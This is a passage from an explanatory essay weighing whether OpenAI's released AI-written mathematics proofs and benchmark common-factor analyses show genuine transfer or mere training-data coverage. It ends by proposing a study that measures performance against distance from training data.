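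By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study which found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the accompanying paper, though the study's lead researcher still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

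The success rate is also unclear. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is not a reliable success rate because OpenAI chose what to publish and has not released the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

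The best evidence in the release is probably its overlap with FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI reports that the model solved many of the 68 problems at once. Bloom had picked the problems in August without knowing which the model could solve, so OpenAI could not have selected an easy set. Outsiders do not know how many attempts the model needed.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released its proofs about the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle, and about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the limits of fast algorithms. It withheld a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, the Yang–Mills claim should carry little weight.

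### A new theorem can be a familiar kind of task

Defenders of the coverage hypothesis can reply that it predicts success in mathematics. Mathematicians have written a vast number of proofs, and automatic checking lets developers give a model extensive practice. Proving a new theorem may therefore be a familiar kind of task, just as playing a new game of chess is for a grandmaster.

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge part of this, noting that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas and that a small change to a known method, missed by everyone, may solve even a famous problem. Experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. The solution to the colouring problem, for instance, uses an elementary argument that removes lines in stages and then extends a colouring back to the original graph.

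The Navier–Stokes result may also be close to existing work. Mathematicians told NPR that people were already closing in on a solution (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Infobae reports that two of those people have accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Even if the accusation is false, the result is a less clear example of transfer than a solution to a problem on which nobody was making progress.

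OpenAI has an answer to the claim about heavy training, at least for an earlier result. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. But this does not rule out heavy training, because a general-purpose model can still have had an enormous amount of mathematical training.

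The reply about familiar tasks is right that proving new theorems is little evidence of a model's ability outside mathematics, since a system could prove hundreds of them and still misjudge parking spaces. The reply is less convincing within mathematics. Some of the solutions contradicted what most experts believed, so the model was not just repeating the prevailing view. If every valid proof counts as a familiar task because other proofs exist, no mathematical result could be evidence of transfer, and the coverage hypothesis would no longer predict anything about mathematics.

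A stricter version of the claim is that the model can combine known techniques but not invent new ones. Experts could test this by studying the proofs. Requiring new techniques would also exclude much good human research, which often consists of combining techniques in ways nobody else has tried.

Mathematicians also have to find good questions, which some consider harder than answering them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test does not measure this. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts, because those questions were very specific or went against expert opinion. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the model did choose good questions, that would be better evidence of transfer than another proof, because a program can score a proof much more easily than the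 quality of a question.

### The common factor in human test scores

Proving a theorem would be evidence that a person has ability outside mathematics, because people who score well on one kind of test tend to score well on others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904 and proposed the factor $g$ to explain it.

Researchers can measure the strength of the pattern with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. In the simplest case, every pair of $K$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, and the share of the variation that this sum captures is

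$$\rho_1 = \frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}.$$

With five tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 52%. In human studies it is typically 40% to 60%.

We can't tell from a large share what causes it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes $g$ as a statistical summary from $g$ as a single mental capacity that makes people good at many things. Some psychologists accept $g$ only as a summary, arguing that different tests draw on overlapping skills or that separate abilities help each other develop.

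### A common factor across models

Krakauer applied the same method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. He collected scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models released in late 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

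One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, far more than in people. Part of this came from progress, since later models were better at everything than early ones. To remove that effect, Krakauer fitted a trend line to each benchmark and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The share fell to 77%, still much larger than chance would produce.

He then compared models from different periods:

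| Period | Models | Benchmarks | Share due to the common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that developers stopped following the same recipe and began to specialise. This is plausible, but the samples are too small to show it. With seven models, a measured correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99. The final figure is even weaker evidence, because four models with unrelated scores on four tests would give a share of about 60% on average. Krakauer treats the results from the last period as descriptive.

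Krakauer also infers that models gain in some abilities at the expense of others, such as knowledge and coding, but the average correlation he reports is no evidence of this. After he removed the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. Subtracting the common factor produces negative correlations almost automatically. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly $-1/4$. Krakauer's own test for a second factor also did not find one.

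### What the common factor can show

The common factor shows that a model that scores better on one of these benchmarks usually scores better on the others. That makes it useful for comparing models, but it cannot show whether coverage or transfer explains the pattern. A company with more money can train a larger model and also buy more data in every subject, so scores would rise together even if nothing learned in one subject helped with another. Krakauer recognises that overlapping training data could produce the pattern. He also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor of 66% but described it as general achievement, not intelligence.

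The factor also says nothing about how uneven a model is compared with people. Here are invented scores for three models:

| Model | Competition mathematics | Judging parking spaces |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% |
| B | 90% | 30% |
| C | 100% | 40% |

The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so a single factor accounts for all of the variation. Yet every model is far better at mathematics than at parking spaces. The analysis measures only differences between models, so it can't detect a weakness they all share. Krakauer's five benchmarks are also all text-based academic or technical tests, and adding everyday scenes could change the result.

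### A study that would separate the hypotheses

A better test would measure how far each task is from a model's training data and plot the model's performance against that distance. It would need a model whose training data is public for every stage, including the reinforcement learning tasks. OLMo 3 is a candidate, since researchers have already searched its pre-training and post-training data.

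The researchers would write new questions in perhaps twenty areas, including mathematics, law, cooking, everyday scenes and family relationships. Before testing the model, they would record how closely each question resembled the most similar examples in the training data and how many such examples there were. They would also record whether the question and those examples could be solved by similar known methods, because a question can have unfamiliar wording but need a familiar method, or the reverse. Large groups of people would answer the same questions to measure their difficulty, because the most unusual questions may also be the hardest.

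A simple way to analyse the results is to estimate

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,d - c\,h,$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success, $d$ is the distance from the training data and $h$ is the difficulty for people. The number $a$ sets the model's general level, and $b$ measures how quickly its performance falls with distance. With $a = 3$ and difficulty held at zero, two values of $b$ would give these success rates:

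| Distance from training data | Steep fall ($b = 1$) | Shallow fall ($b = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 27% | 88% |

The coverage hypothesis predicts a steep fall in nearly every area. It also predicts that most differences between areas will disappear once the analysis accounts for distance, so the model would be about as good at everyday scenes as at mathematics if it had similar amounts of relevant training in both. The transfer hypothesis predicts a shallow fall in most areas, with any large gaps due to specific problems such as poor perception. The truth could differ by area, with wide transfer in mathematics and very little in judgements about physical objects.

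Distance might still correlate with something else that affects performance, such as how clearly people write about a subject. An experiment could address this by retraining the model on data that excludes some randomly chosen topics. If its performance on those topics collapsed, that would support coverage, but if it could still do most of the tasks using what it had learned elsewhere, that would support transfer.

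Training a large model several times would be expensive, and an open model might behave differently from GPT-6 Astra. The companies could do the distance study much more cheaply on their existing models, because they already have the training data. They could keep the data private as long as an independent team could choose the questions, measure the distances and check the results.
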